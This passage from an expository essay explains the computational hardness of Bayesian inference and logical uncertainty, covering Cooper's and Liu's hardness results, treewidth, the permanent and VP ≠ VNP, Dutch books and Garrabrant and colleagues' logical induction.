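Without evidence, a bound on absolute error is much easier to meet. We can estimate how often the output node is true by repeatedly tossing the coins and working out the output. About 1,060 runs are enough to get within 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence, no matter how many variables there are. Conditioning makes the problem hard. Suppose a method could estimate any conditional probability in the network to within 0.4, and we use it to estimate the probability that x1 is true given that the output is true. The right answer is 1/2, so the method may return anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If it returns 0.6, the true probability is at least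 0.2, so if the formula has any solution, it has one with x1 true. We then add x1 = true to the evidence and estimate the probability that x2 is true. The right answer is 0, so the method returns at most 0.4, and x2 must be false. For x3 it returns at least 0.6. Together these answers give the solution true, false, true, which is easy to check.

A formula with n variables needs n such questions. If the formula has no solution, the answers are meaningless, but the setting they produce fails the check. The argument works for any ε below 1/2. At ε = 1/2 the problem is trivial, because the answer 1/2 is never off by more than that. So guaranteeing any improvement on that answer is NP-hard in the worst case.

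Keeping only the runs that match the evidence can fail here, as with the large primes, because matches may be too rare. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, also point out that it is hard to find out in advance how many runs to allow. If the probability of a match is zero, no number is enough, and determining whether it is zero is NP-hard.

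### How noise can help

Apart from the initial coin tosses, every node in Cooper's network is certain to be true or certain to be false once its parents are fixed. This matters because *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) shows that approximation is hard only when networks can have conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Without such probabilities, a randomised algorithm can find a relative approximation efficiently. Huggins states the requirement as a limit on how much a node's parents can change the probability of any of its values. For every value, the ratio between its highest and lowest conditional probabilities must be at most polynomial in the size of the network.

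Suppose that the output node gives the wrong value 1 per cent of the time. It is then true in at least 1 per cent of runs, whatever the formula, so collecting runs that match the evidence takes little computation. But if the formula has one solution among 2¹⁰⁰ settings, the output node is wrong in practically every run kept, and the correct posterior is almost the same as the prior. The noise makes the problem easier by removing almost all the information that the output gave about the solution, so an efficient approximation does little to help find it.

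The benefit of excluding extreme probabilities also depends on whether the task is to compute the probability of one variable or to find the single most probable explanation of the evidence. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi show in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that finding the best explanation, or one close to it, remains NP-hard even without extreme probabilities.

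Dagum and Chavez identify another favourable case using a "dependence value", which combines the strength of all the links in a network and equals 1 when nothing depends on anything unobserved. If this value grows only polynomially with the number of nodes, their sampling algorithm runs in polynomial time, even though exact inference on these networks is NP-hard. The condition is strict because the strengths multiply. If each of 20 nodes contributes a factor of 2, the dependence value is about a million. But evidence can lower it, because a node whose parents are known no longer contributes. Their algorithm can thus get faster as the agent observes more, whereas sampling that keeps only the runs matching the evidence gets slower.

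Approximate inference can also work well in very dense networks. *Inference in Multilayer Networks via Large Deviation Bounds* considers networks in which each node has many parents, whose influences tend to average out. Its algorithms compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a probability, and the gap between them shrinks to zero as the number of parents goes to infinity.

### A posterior that no program can compute

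In all these networks, an agent with enough time could find the exact answer by listing every case. With continuous quantities, finding the exact answer may be impossible. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, were motivated by probabilistic programming languages, in which a user writes a sampler and the system tries to calculate conditional probabilities from it. They prove that no general procedure can do this for every sampler, even with unlimited time.

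They call a distribution computable if a program can sample from it to any desired accuracy. Their proof constructs a computable joint distribution of two quantities in which the conditional distribution of one given the other is not computable. A sampler along the same lines looks like this:

```
Pick a computer program at random, choosing program n with probability 2^(−n).
Print an endless string x of binary digits, running program n one step per digit.
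Each digit is a fair coin toss, except that the digit just after
    program n stops is 1 with probability 2/3.
```

Anyone can run this sampler for as many digits as they like, because they only need to know whether the program has stopped yet, not whether it ever will. Suppose that someone sees x and wants the posterior over programs. If program n never stops, it makes every string equally likely. If it does stop, one digit is biased, which multiplies the likelihood of x by 4/3 if that digit is 1 and by 2/3 if it is 0. The posterior odds of program n against a program that obviously runs forever, divided by their prior odds, are therefore 1 if program n never stops, and 4/3 or 2/3 if it does. Anyone who could calculate the posterior accurately could use this ratio to work out which programs stop, and Turing's result rules that out.

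An agent can still calculate the posterior given the first thousand digits, or the first million. These posteriors converge on the right one, but the agent can't tell how close any of them is, just as it can't with Solomonoff's sum. Ackerman and colleagues also construct an example in which the conditional probabilities vary smoothly with the evidence and are still uncomputable, so the problem doesn't depend on the distribution being jagged.

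They also show that conditioning becomes computable again if the observation includes independent noise with a bounded, computable probability density. In the example, noise of about one part in a thousand would hide all but about the first ten binary digits. A program that stops after a million steps would barely affect the likelihood of the reading, so the agent could safely stop running programs at some point. Conditioning is also computable when the observed quantity is discrete, or when a computable conditional density exists. Huang, Morrisett and Spitters (2018), in *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs*, remark that these pathologies don't arise in practice. For an agent with real instruments, which give finite and noisy readings, the theorem matters less than the fact that a computable answer may take too long to compute.

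### Choosing well without knowing the probability

To choose between two actions, an agent may only need to know which side of a threshold the posterior probability is on, not the probability itself. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, asks whether this makes the problem easier, and in general it doesn't.

Consider an investor deciding whether to buy into a company that is equally likely to be sound or failing. Buying if the company is sound or staying out if it is failing pays 3, and the wrong decision pays 1. The company publishes a report, and the investor knows the sampler that produced it, a circuit that takes the company's condition and some random bits and outputs the report as a string of bits. The investor doesn't have a table of likelihoods.

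Liu defines a selector as a rule that takes the description of the sampler and the report received, and returns an action. A tractable selector must run in time polynomial in the combined length of these two inputs and work for every possible sampler. The prior, the payoffs, the possible conditions and the possible actions are fixed in advance, so none of the difficulty can come from them.

An investor who ignores the report and always buys earns 3 or 1. That is at least 1/3 of the best possible payoff after every report. On average it is 2, or 2/3 of what an investor who knew the company's condition would earn. Liu's four theorems, applied to this game, show that these are also the best guarantees a tractable selector can give:

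| Guarantee required | Best possible in polynomial time | Assumption | If only a few different reports are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best action after every report | Impossible | P ≠ PP | Still impossible with two |
| A fraction of the best payoff after every report | 1/3 | P ≠ NP | Still 1/3 with two |
| A fraction of the best average payoff | 2/3 | BPP ≠ SZK | Unknown |
| The same, but a randomised selector may fail with some fixed probability | 2/3 | BPP ≠ SZK | Any fraction below 1 |

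In the general version of the first theorem, exact Bayesian choice is tractable only if one action is best in every state, so that there is nothing to learn. This result depends on the assumption that P ≠ PP, where PP is a class that includes the problem of deciding whether more than half the assignments to a formula's variables satisfy it. Because PP contains NP, this is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP.

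The proof builds a sampler whose report answers that majority question. Take a formula and let z be the fraction of settings that satisfy it. The sampler tries a random setting. If the setting satisfies the formula, the company publishes report A with probability 3/4 when sound and 1/4 when failing. If the setting doesn't satisfy it, the two probabilities swap. Whenever the company doesn't publish A, it publishes B. Bayes' rule then gives

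P(sound | A) = 1/4 + z/2

This is above 1/2 exactly when z is. So an investor who always makes the best choice after report A can tell whether most settings satisfy the formula. In the three-variable formula above, z is 1/4 and the posterior is 3/8, so the investor should stay out. (Liu's full proof alters the formula slightly so that the posterior never falls exactly on 1/2.)

Taken alone, this theorem isn't very worrying, because the loss from choosing wrongly can be negligible. If one more than half of the possible assignments satisfy a formula with 100 variables, the right choice is worth only about 10⁻³⁰ more than the wrong one.

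The second theorem removes this escape. The investor now only has to earn some fraction c of the best available expected payoff after each report. Liu uses two formulas. A sound company tries a random setting of the first formula's variables and publishes A if the setting satisfies the formula. A failing company does the same with the second formula. If only the first formula has a solution, report A proves that the company is sound. Staying out would then earn 1 instead of 3, so a selector that guarantees more than 1/3 of the best payoff has to buy. So if the selector stays out, the first formula can't be the only one with a solution, and it is safe to discard it. If the selector buys, it is safe to discard the second.

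This is enough to solve any satisfiability problem. We split a formula into one version with x1 true and another with x1 false, the selector discards one, and we split the other on x2, and so on. After n rounds, only one setting of the n variables remains to be checked, as in the search with approximate probabilities.

An investor who can toss a coin can guarantee more. Buying with probability 1/2 gives an expected payoff of 2 whatever the company's condition, which is at least 2/3 of the best possible after every report. But this strategy also ignores the report, and Liu shows that guaranteeing more than 2/3 is again intractable, now assuming that RP and NP differ.

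The fractions shouldn't be taken too literally, because they depend on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff doesn't change which action is best, but an investor who ignores the report would then be sure of 11/13 of the optimum instead of 1/3. Whatever the scale, a tractable selector can guarantee only what it would get by ignoring the evidence.

### Good performance on average

Requiring a guarantee after every report may still seem too strict. In the proof of the second theorem, report A appears only about once in 2.5 × 10³⁰ reports if the first formula has one solution in 2¹⁰⁰ and the second has none. An investor could reasonably ignore a report that rare, so Liu's third theorem considers the average payoff over all reports.

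The assumption here is that BPP and SZK differ. BPP is the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with a small chance of error in either direction. SZK includes the problem of deciding whether the outputs of two samplers are distributed very differently or almost identically. Liu points out that this assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but that computer scientists widely believe it because several cryptographic systems depend on problems in SZK being hard.

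Suppose a sound company draws its report from one sampler and a failing company draws its report from the other. A standard technique first modifies the samplers so that their outputs either hardly overlap or are nearly indistinguishable. If the outputs hardly overlap, the investor can almost always tell the company's condition from the report, and the best average payoff is close to 3. A selector that guaranteed 80 per cent of the optimum would then earn nearly 2.4. If the outputs are nearly indistinguishable, no selector can earn much more than 2. So someone could run the selector on a few hundred simulated companies and tell from its average payoff which case they were in. This test would be a fast randomised algorithm for the original problem, which is assumed to have none.

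For a more familiar example, suppose the company publishes a single word, "sound" or "failing", encrypted with somebody else's public key. The investor knows every step of the process and could easily produce such reports. Each encrypted message stands for only one of the words, so the report fully determines the answer. Yet if the encryption is good, the investor can do no better than guess. An ideal agent with the same prior would earn 3 every time, and the entire difference comes from inference.

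Liu's fourth theorem allows a randomised selector that meets its target only with some fixed probability. The limit stays at 2/3. At this point, however, the number of possible reports starts to matter. If K different reports are possible and K is at most polynomial in the size of the sampler's description, a simple method works:

1. Run the sampler N times for a sound company and N times for a failing one.
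2. When the real report arrives, count how many simulated reports of each kind match it exactly.
3. Buy if more of the matches came from sound companies, and stay out if more came from failing ones. If nothing matches, take some default action.

Liu proves how large N needs to be. In the investor's game, about 2,400 simulations of each condition are enough to reach 90 per cent of the optimum with 95 per cent confidence when there are 10 possible reports, and about 157,000 are enough when there are 1,000. The number grows in proportion to K, so a report of 100 freely varying bits would need about 2 × 10³². Liu also shows that no method that learns only from a fixed batch of simulated reports can improve on this growth rate in general.

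When there are few possible reports, most occur often enough in simulation for the agent to learn what they mean. The agent misjudges a report only when it is rare or when the two actions are almost equally good after it, so its mistakes do little harm. Choosing exactly is still intractable in this setting, even with two possible reports. It is not known whether a selector without randomness could also do well on average, though Liu expects that it could.

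The successful method only runs the sampler, without examining how it works. Liu concludes that, in the worst case, knowing the full process that generates the evidence may be no more useful than being able to run it. This weakens the case that intelligence lies in the prior, at least if having a prior means having a sampler. An agent with a sampler may be unable to guarantee a better payoff than one that ignores the evidence.

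### Is approximation a cure?

Statisticians still compute useful posteriors every day. Cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian often answer the hardness results by saying that people only approximate the exact calculation. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij reply that approximation is not enough to make the models tractable.

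Their example is the search for the most probable explanation, which many models of vision, language and social understanding use. The input is a set of observations, a set of hypotheses that may each be true or false, and a network connecting them. The output is the most probable assignment of truth values to the hypotheses, given the observations. Finding it is NP-hard, and so is finding an assignment whose probability is close to the highest. It is even NP-hard to find one whose probability is at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1, including values as low as 1 per cent.

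Modellers' approximate algorithms can run quickly and work well, but Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the algorithms do so on a subset of the possible inputs, while the model as stated covers all of them. The researchers want modellers to say which restriction on the inputs makes the problem easy and whether it is plausible for the mental ability in question. Under a suitable restriction, the exact calculation may be tractable too, in which case the model doesn't need approximation to be feasible.

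This argument is right about approximation on its own, but approximation can still help once the inputs are restricted. Exact inference remains NP-hard on Dagum and Chavez's networks with weak dependencies, but fast approximation is possible. The same is true of Liu's samplers with few possible signals. In each case the agent needs both the restriction and the tolerance for error.

### Treewidth

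The best-known restriction is on how tangled a network is. In a chain of 100 true-or-false variables, for example, each variable depends only on the one before. Working along the chain gives the probability that the last variable is true much more quickly than going through all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of values. The probabilities for the first variable and the table for the second give the probabilities for the second, after which the first is no longer needed. Each step takes four multiplications and two additions, so the 99 steps take 396 multiplications and 198 additions.

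The same method works on other networks, but removing a variable means recording how all its remaining neighbours depend on one another. Treewidth measures how large these records get, as the largest number of neighbours any variable has when it is removed, using the best possible removal order. A chain has a treewidth of 1. A 10 by 10 square grid of binary variables has a treewidth of 10, so the largest calculation involves 11 variables at once, or 2,048 combinations. A 100 by 100 grid has a treewidth of 100, which makes the method infeasible.

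Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, calls it well known that exact inference is tractable if both the network's treewidth and the number of values each variable can take are bounded. Treewidth is measured after linking any two parents that share a child, because evidence about the child makes them dependent. Researchers understand less well which restrictions make approximate inference tractable, and the paper investigates this question.

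Another option is to limit the reasoning as well as the model. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (Ge, Juba and Nilsson, 2025) describes a logic for statements about probabilities and averages that can cover infinitely many objects. Its inference procedure returns the tightest bounds it can derive using proofs of limited complexity. For a fixed limit, the procedure runs in polynomial time, but a low limit may leave the bounds too wide to be useful, though still correct. Other researchers choose priors that take little computation to update.

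### What worst-case results leave open

Liu's impossibility results all concern the worst case, as Liu emphasises. They show that no single fast method handles every sampler, but particular samplers may be easy because their likelihoods have a convenient formula or because a few summary numbers capture everything relevant in the evidence. "Polynomial time" is also only a rough guide to what is practical, since a polynomial method can be too slow to use and an exponential one can be fast enough on small problems.

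How reassuring this is depends on where the evidence comes from. There is no reason to expect nature to produce the hardest cases, but a company that wants investors to misread its accounts has a motive to choose them. Liu suggests studying senders who deliberately make their signals take a lot of computation to interpret, since for any fast selector there is some sampler that makes it fail.

Some problems are also hard on typical evidence, not just in the worst case. Ackerman and colleagues mention one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If someone draws a random string and reveals only the function's output, then under standard cryptographic assumptions it is hard to sample from the posterior over strings. Multiplying two large random primes is believed to be such a function. If these assumptions hold, hardness is not limited to contrived examples, though the networks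 people build to describe diseases or machine faults may well be very different from these cases.

### P, NP and the permanent

Most of these results assume that P ≠ NP, or something close to it. That question was still open in early December 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 张 (2026) describes this as the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and cites an Oxford researcher's view that P versus NP still needs new methods.

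The result concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) defines it as follows: pick one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply the numbers picked, and add up these products over every possible way of picking. The determinant has the same definition except that some of the products are subtracted. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, uses this example:

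```
1  2  3
4  5  6
7  8  9
```

Its determinant is 0 and its permanent is 450.

The permanent arises in Bayesian inference. Suppose three people each wrote one of three unsigned letters. Let the rows stand for letters and the columns for people, and let each number be proportional to the likelihood that the person would write the letter. If all six ways of matching letters to people have the same prior probability, the posterior probability of a matching is the product of its three numbers divided by the permanent, which is the sum of all six products. Here the products are 45, 48, 72, 84, 96 and 105, so the most probable matching has a posterior probability of 105/450, or about 23 per cent. The third person wrote the first letter in two of the matchings, with products 96 and 105, so the posterior probability that they wrote it is 201/450, or about 45 per cent.

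With 20 letters there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ matchings. The best known exact methods avoid listing them all, but the work still roughly doubles with each extra letter. The determinant can be computed in polynomial time because its minus signs allow a great deal of cancellation.

VP ≠ VNP means that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent if one uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the central result of Anthropic's paper is that the number of operations must grow faster than any polynomial. This matters for inference because the method for chains and grids only adds and multiplies probabilities. Mathematicians already knew that such methods, which never subtract, can't compute permanents efficiently. The new theorem also covers methods that subtract, and it doesn't rest on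 an unproved assumption like P ≠ NP.

The theorem doesn't settle P versus NP, because an ordinary computer can manipulate the individual digits of numbers, make comparisons and branch, and nobody has ruled out a fast way of computing permanents that uses these operations. Naru News notes that a version of P ≠ NP is known to imply VP ≠ VNP, but that no implication is known in the other direction.

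The theorem also applies only to the exact sum. Standard methods for assigning workers to jobs can find the single most probable matching in polynomial time. This is the reverse of the factoring example, where the sum was trivial and the search was hard. Because likelihoods are never negative, a randomised algorithm known since the early 2000s can also estimate the permanent to within 1 per cent, or any other fixed relative error, in polynomial time.

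## Uncertainty about the results of one's own calculations

An agent that can't finish a calculation still has to believe something about the result. The product 8,051 is again an example. If either prime were below 80, the product could be at most 79 × 97 = 7,663, so both primes must be among 83, 89 and 97. Of the six products these can form, only 83 × 97 and 89 × 89 end in 1. An agent that has got this far might give 83 × 97 a probability of 2/3 and 89 × 89 a probability of 1/3, because the game produces any given pair of different primes twice as often as any given repeated prime. Calculating 89 × 89 = 7,921 then rules out the repeated prime.

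This person's probability for 83 and 97 went from 2/441 to 2/3 to 1, though the only evidence they received was the product, at the start. Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 1 as soon as the product is known, and never gives 2/3. This kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. The standard theory of probability doesn't allow for it.

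### Why a coherent agent knows every theorem

An agent is coherent if its degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability. By these axioms, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a coherent agent must be as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation. Either way, a coherent agent can't give the claim a probability of 1/10, as most people would before doing the calculation. A coherent agent has to give every theorem a probability of 1, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience.

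Aaronson gives a 96 per cent probability that P and NP differ. This breaks the same rule unless the usual axioms of mathematics leave the question undecided, because a coherent agent would have known from the beginning any answer that follows from those axioms.

More computing power would help with any particular digit, but no computer, however fast, can calculate coherent probabilities for the whole of arithmetic. Coherence requires giving a probability of 1 to every provable statement and 0 to every refutable one. A program that did this would separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no program can do so.

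### The sure-loss argument

Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the axioms with an argument about betting. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true, at a price in dollars equal to its probability for the claim. If the agent's prices break the axioms, a bookmaker can combine such bets into a Dutch book, a set of bets on which the agent loses money whatever happens.

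An agent that prices a $1 ticket on "the digit is a 7" at 10 cents is open to a Dutch book. If the digit is a 7, the bookmaker buys the ticket from the agent for 10 cents and collects $1. If it isn't, the bookmaker sells the agent the ticket for 10 cents and never pays out. The agent's loss is logically certain, since no consistent description of the world has a different digit in that place. But the bookmaker has to know the digit to choose the right bet, which Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with pointing out in 1990. An agent safe from every Dutch book would have to be logically omniscient, because the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks.

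The argument therefore implies that the probability should be 0 or 1, but not which. An agent that adopts one of these values without knowing which is correct can do worse than one that keeps an intermediate probability. Suppose an agent sells tickets on a thousand remote digits, about a hundred of which are 7s, and each ticket pays $1 if its digit is a 7. At 10 cents a ticket, the agent takes in $100 and pays out about $100. If it becomes certain that none of the digits is a 7, it gives the tickets away and loses about $100, even though about 900 of its thousand probabilities are now exactly right.

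### Relaxing the axioms

Savage, whose axioms are a standard foundation for the theory of ideal choice, raised the problem in 1967. Those axioms require a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute it first, even if the computation costs more than the person could win. Savage wanted a theory that took into account the resources that thinking uses.

Ian Hacking answered in the same year by weakening the coherence requirement. In his scheme, a situation counts as possible for a person until they know that it isn't, so their probabilities only have to respect the implications they have already noticed. This permits a probability of 1/10 for a given value of an uncomputed digit, but it also permits 9/10. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the axioms in this way doesn't explain how to assign probabilities before a proof is found.

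The statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that coherence requires omniscience, and later called estimates that change through thinking alone "dynamic probabilities". In chess, for example, the position on the board already settles the result of perfect play, but a program's estimate of that result keeps changing as it searches. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that such estimates can't be expected to obey the probability axioms because obeying them takes computation the agent no longer has. Many later theories of bounded rationality nevertheless have the agent assign ordinary probabilities to the results of unfinished computations.

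Daniel Garber took up the subject in 1983 because of a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein found in 1915 that general relativity gave the right figure, physicists took this as strong support for the new theory. But an ideal Bayesian would already have taken the orbit into account and known what the theory implied, so it would have learned nothing from Einstein's calculation.

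Garber's solution was to treat "this theory implies that observation" as a separate statement, which the agent can doubt and later condition on. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 1/10 before working out its prediction. If the theory is true, the prediction has to match the known orbit. If it is false, suppose the prediction could be any of 20 equally likely values. Finding a match then raises the probability of the theory to

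(1/10 × 1) / (1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 1/20) ≈ 0.69

The result of the calculation counts as new evidence, and Bayes' rule applies as usual. The 2/3 for 8,051 comes from conditioning in the same way on "both primes are above 80 and their product ends in 1" instead of on the product itself. However, Garber's agent must still recognise everything that follows from its statements by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". That includes knowing whether any formula is satisfiable, which is the NP-complete problem that Cooper's theorem relies on.

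In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed a definition of coherence that takes the agent's limits into account. The agent assigns probabilities only to a limited set of sentences, and these probabilities need to agree only with the deductions it can carry out. Beliefs that are coherent for an agent with a minute to think could therefore be incoherent for one with a day, because it can carry out more deductions.

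### Trading in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the betting argument but limited the bookmaker's computing power. Every day, their reasoner announces prices for the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if true and nothing if false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 per cent. The reasoner also receives a slowly growing list of theorems, which on day n might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The aim is to reach sensible prices well before the proofs arrive.

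The bookmakers are programs called traders that place orders to buy and sell shares. A trader's orders can depend on the day's prices, but they must change continuously as the prices change. The trader must also write its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

The continuity rule deals with sentences like "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and each share is worth $1. At 50 cents or more, it is false and each share is worthless. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. If its orders change continuously, there is some price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

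A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A gain or loss is possible if it would result from some assignment of true and false to sentences that the theorems listed so far have not ruled out. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $4.50, and it gains 50 cents every day from then on.

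Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms imply that at least one of two sentences is true but don't determine which. A trader that buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents spends $5 on shares worth at least $10.

A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. This is the requirement that an agent avoid Dutch books, restricted to bookmakers with limited computing power.

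### Finding the prices

With a single trader, some set of prices always meets this condition. Suppose we adjust prices by raising the price of each sentence the trader would buy and lowering the price of each one it would sell. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't gain anything.

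Suppose a sceptic and an optimist trade shares in the claim that a certain digit is a 7. At a price of p dollars, the sceptic orders 3 × (0.1 − p) shares and the optimist orders 0.5 − p, where a negative order is a sale. The orders cancel when p is 0.2. The sceptic then sells 0.3 shares to the optimist for 6 cents, and keeps the money if the digit is not a 7.

The full algorithm does this for all polynomial-time traders together. On day n it takes these steps:

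1. Take the first n traders from a list that includes every polynomial-time trader.
2. Make a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b, and scale down each copy's orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars.
3. Multiply the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b), and add all the orders together, as if they came from one large firm.
4. Search for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences are true.

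The firm's total gain over all time is less than $1, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + .... The budgets and weights ensure that the copies' losses reduce the firm's total by at most $2, so if any one copy could gain without limit, the firm could too, however small that copy's weight. Therefore no copy can gain without limit, and neither can any trader on the list.

### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

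Garrabrant and colleagues derive all their other results from the fact that no trader can exploit the market. For example, the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent, so the probability of every theorem approaches 1.

Limiting coherence is easy to achieve. A reasoner could give every sentence a probability of 0 and change it to 1 when a proof turned up, and every theorem would end at 1. The more interesting results concern the probabilities before a proof is found. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. One can prove it for a particular input n by running the program, which takes 2ⁿ days, so the proof for input 50 would take about 10¹⁵ days. Yet for every large enough n, a logical inductor gives the statement about input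 n a probability close to 1 by day n. Otherwise a trader could keep buying shares in these statements at prices below 95 cents and gain at least 5 cents on each when its proof arrived, without limit.

This holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, a fellow mathematician who produced formulas without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one.

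A logical inductor also learns relations between sentences. It may be unable to predict whether the program will print 0, 1 or 2 for a given input, but its probabilities for the three outcomes eventually add up to nearly 1. If no efficient method can pick out places in π where 7s are more or less common than usual, the theory requires the inductor's probability that a remote digit is a 7 to approach 10 per cent, a value that the axioms forbade.

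The same market can learn about the physical world. If the language includes symbols for a series of observations, and the axioms imply nothing about them, then the market's limiting probability for any string of observations is at least a fixed fraction of the string's probability under Solomonoff's prior M. But for some strings, M's probability is smaller than the market's by an arbitrarily large factor, partly because a logical inductor gives positive weight to the set of all consistent ways of completing arithmetic and M gives it none.

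### No deadline

None of these theorems specifies when the good behaviour begins, and the definition places no constraint on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is changed to zero. The same is true for any finite number of days.

Their construction does limit how much a trader can gain, but the limit is very weak. Since the firm gains less than $1 and the other copies together lose it at most $2, trader k's copy with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the twentieth trader on the list with a budget of $1, that is about $6.3 million. If this trader gained 5 cents each time it caught the market underpricing a theorem, it could do so about 126 million times before reaching the limit. A trader could easily come much later in the list, since there are about a million programs of 20 bits,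 and for the millionth trader the limit is a number with about 300,000 digits. The limit also covers only the mistakes that the trader bets on, and the trader may have to wait a very long time for each proof before it can bet again. Solomonoff's predictor has a far tighter bound on its errors, and it learns the true symbol immediately after each prediction.

The running time is enormous as well. Suppose the firm trades in 100 sentences on some day. If prices are in whole cents, there are about 2.7 × 10²⁰⁰ possible price lists, and the algorithm may have to test each one against up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false. To keep the traders within their budgets, the algorithm must also find out which of these combinations fit the known theorems, which is a satisfiability problem.

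A better algorithm could reduce the computation needed, but no logical inductor can run in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could run the same program to find today's price for "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", and so work out whether the sentence was true. It could then place a fixed order, which the continuity rule allows, and gain at least 50 cents each time. A logical inductor always needs more computing power than the traders it must prevent from exploiting it. Restricting the traders further, say to time proportional to n², makes a faster inductor possible, but that inductor will miss more patterns.

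*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers priors that a program can approach only in the limit. It accepts that long-run results can be useful, since statisticians rely on them all the time, but notes that statisticians also have results about how fast their estimates converge. Without those, a reasoner can't tell whether its current probability is too high or too low. The same criticism applies to the limiting probabilities of a logical inductor.

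*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* suggested estimating how much computation a logical inductor needs for particular tasks as a way to make progress. Useful guarantees for finite times still seem to be missing. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to open problems for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty, using the original condition, which limits a trader's profit over all time but sets no date by which the inductor's probabilities must be reliable.

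### Conditioning on the results of calculations

The prices in a logical inductor change because of computation, with no new observation of the world, and today's prices are generally not yesterday's prices conditioned on the latest theorems. Early on, conditioning may not even make sense. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market whose prices on day 17 do not yet follow the rules for "and", so that "A and B" is priced at 12 cents but B at only 1 cent. The usual formula would then make the probability of A given B 1,200 per cent. They cap such values at 100 per cent and prove that the conditional prices still form a logical inductor for the original axioms with B added, so conditioning on a new axiom works in the long run.

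Garber counted the results of calculations as evidence, which would let a defender of the prior reply that all learning is conditioning. This works well for 8,051, because the agent can quickly see what the last digit implies. In general, though, the agent would need a coherent prior over every statement about what its calculations might show, and making it coherent would take the computation that the prior was supposed to replace. *Embedded Agency* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from the agent's size. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, and has to revise its beliefs in ways that don't fit the standard Bayesian framework.

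A logical inductor has something like a prior in its list of traders and their starting weights. Traders that bet well can bet more later, while those that bet badly use up their budgets, much as hypotheses gain and lose probability under Bayes' rule. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as a Solomonoff-style approach. But Solomonoff's programs are hypotheses about what produces the evidence, whereas the traders are methods for detecting mispriced sentences, so their starting weights are closer to a prior over ways of reasoning.

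This makes it hard to say that intelligence lies in the prior rather than the inference. What a bounded agent should believe about 8,051 depends on what it has computed so far, as well as on its prior and its evidence.

### Ngo's objection and logical inductors

Ngo objected to the ideal Bayesian on the grounds that simulating every possible universe isn't much like thinking. A logical inductor does better in one respect, because it assigns probabilities to questions it hasn't settled and generalises from the cases it has checked. Mathematicians do this constantly, but Solomonoff's predictor and Block's table never need to.

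The published algorithm, however, runs every polynomial-time trader in turn and finds its prices by brute force, which is hardly closer to thinking than running every program is. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't "think about what to think about", so it can't devote more computation to the sentences that matter for a decision.

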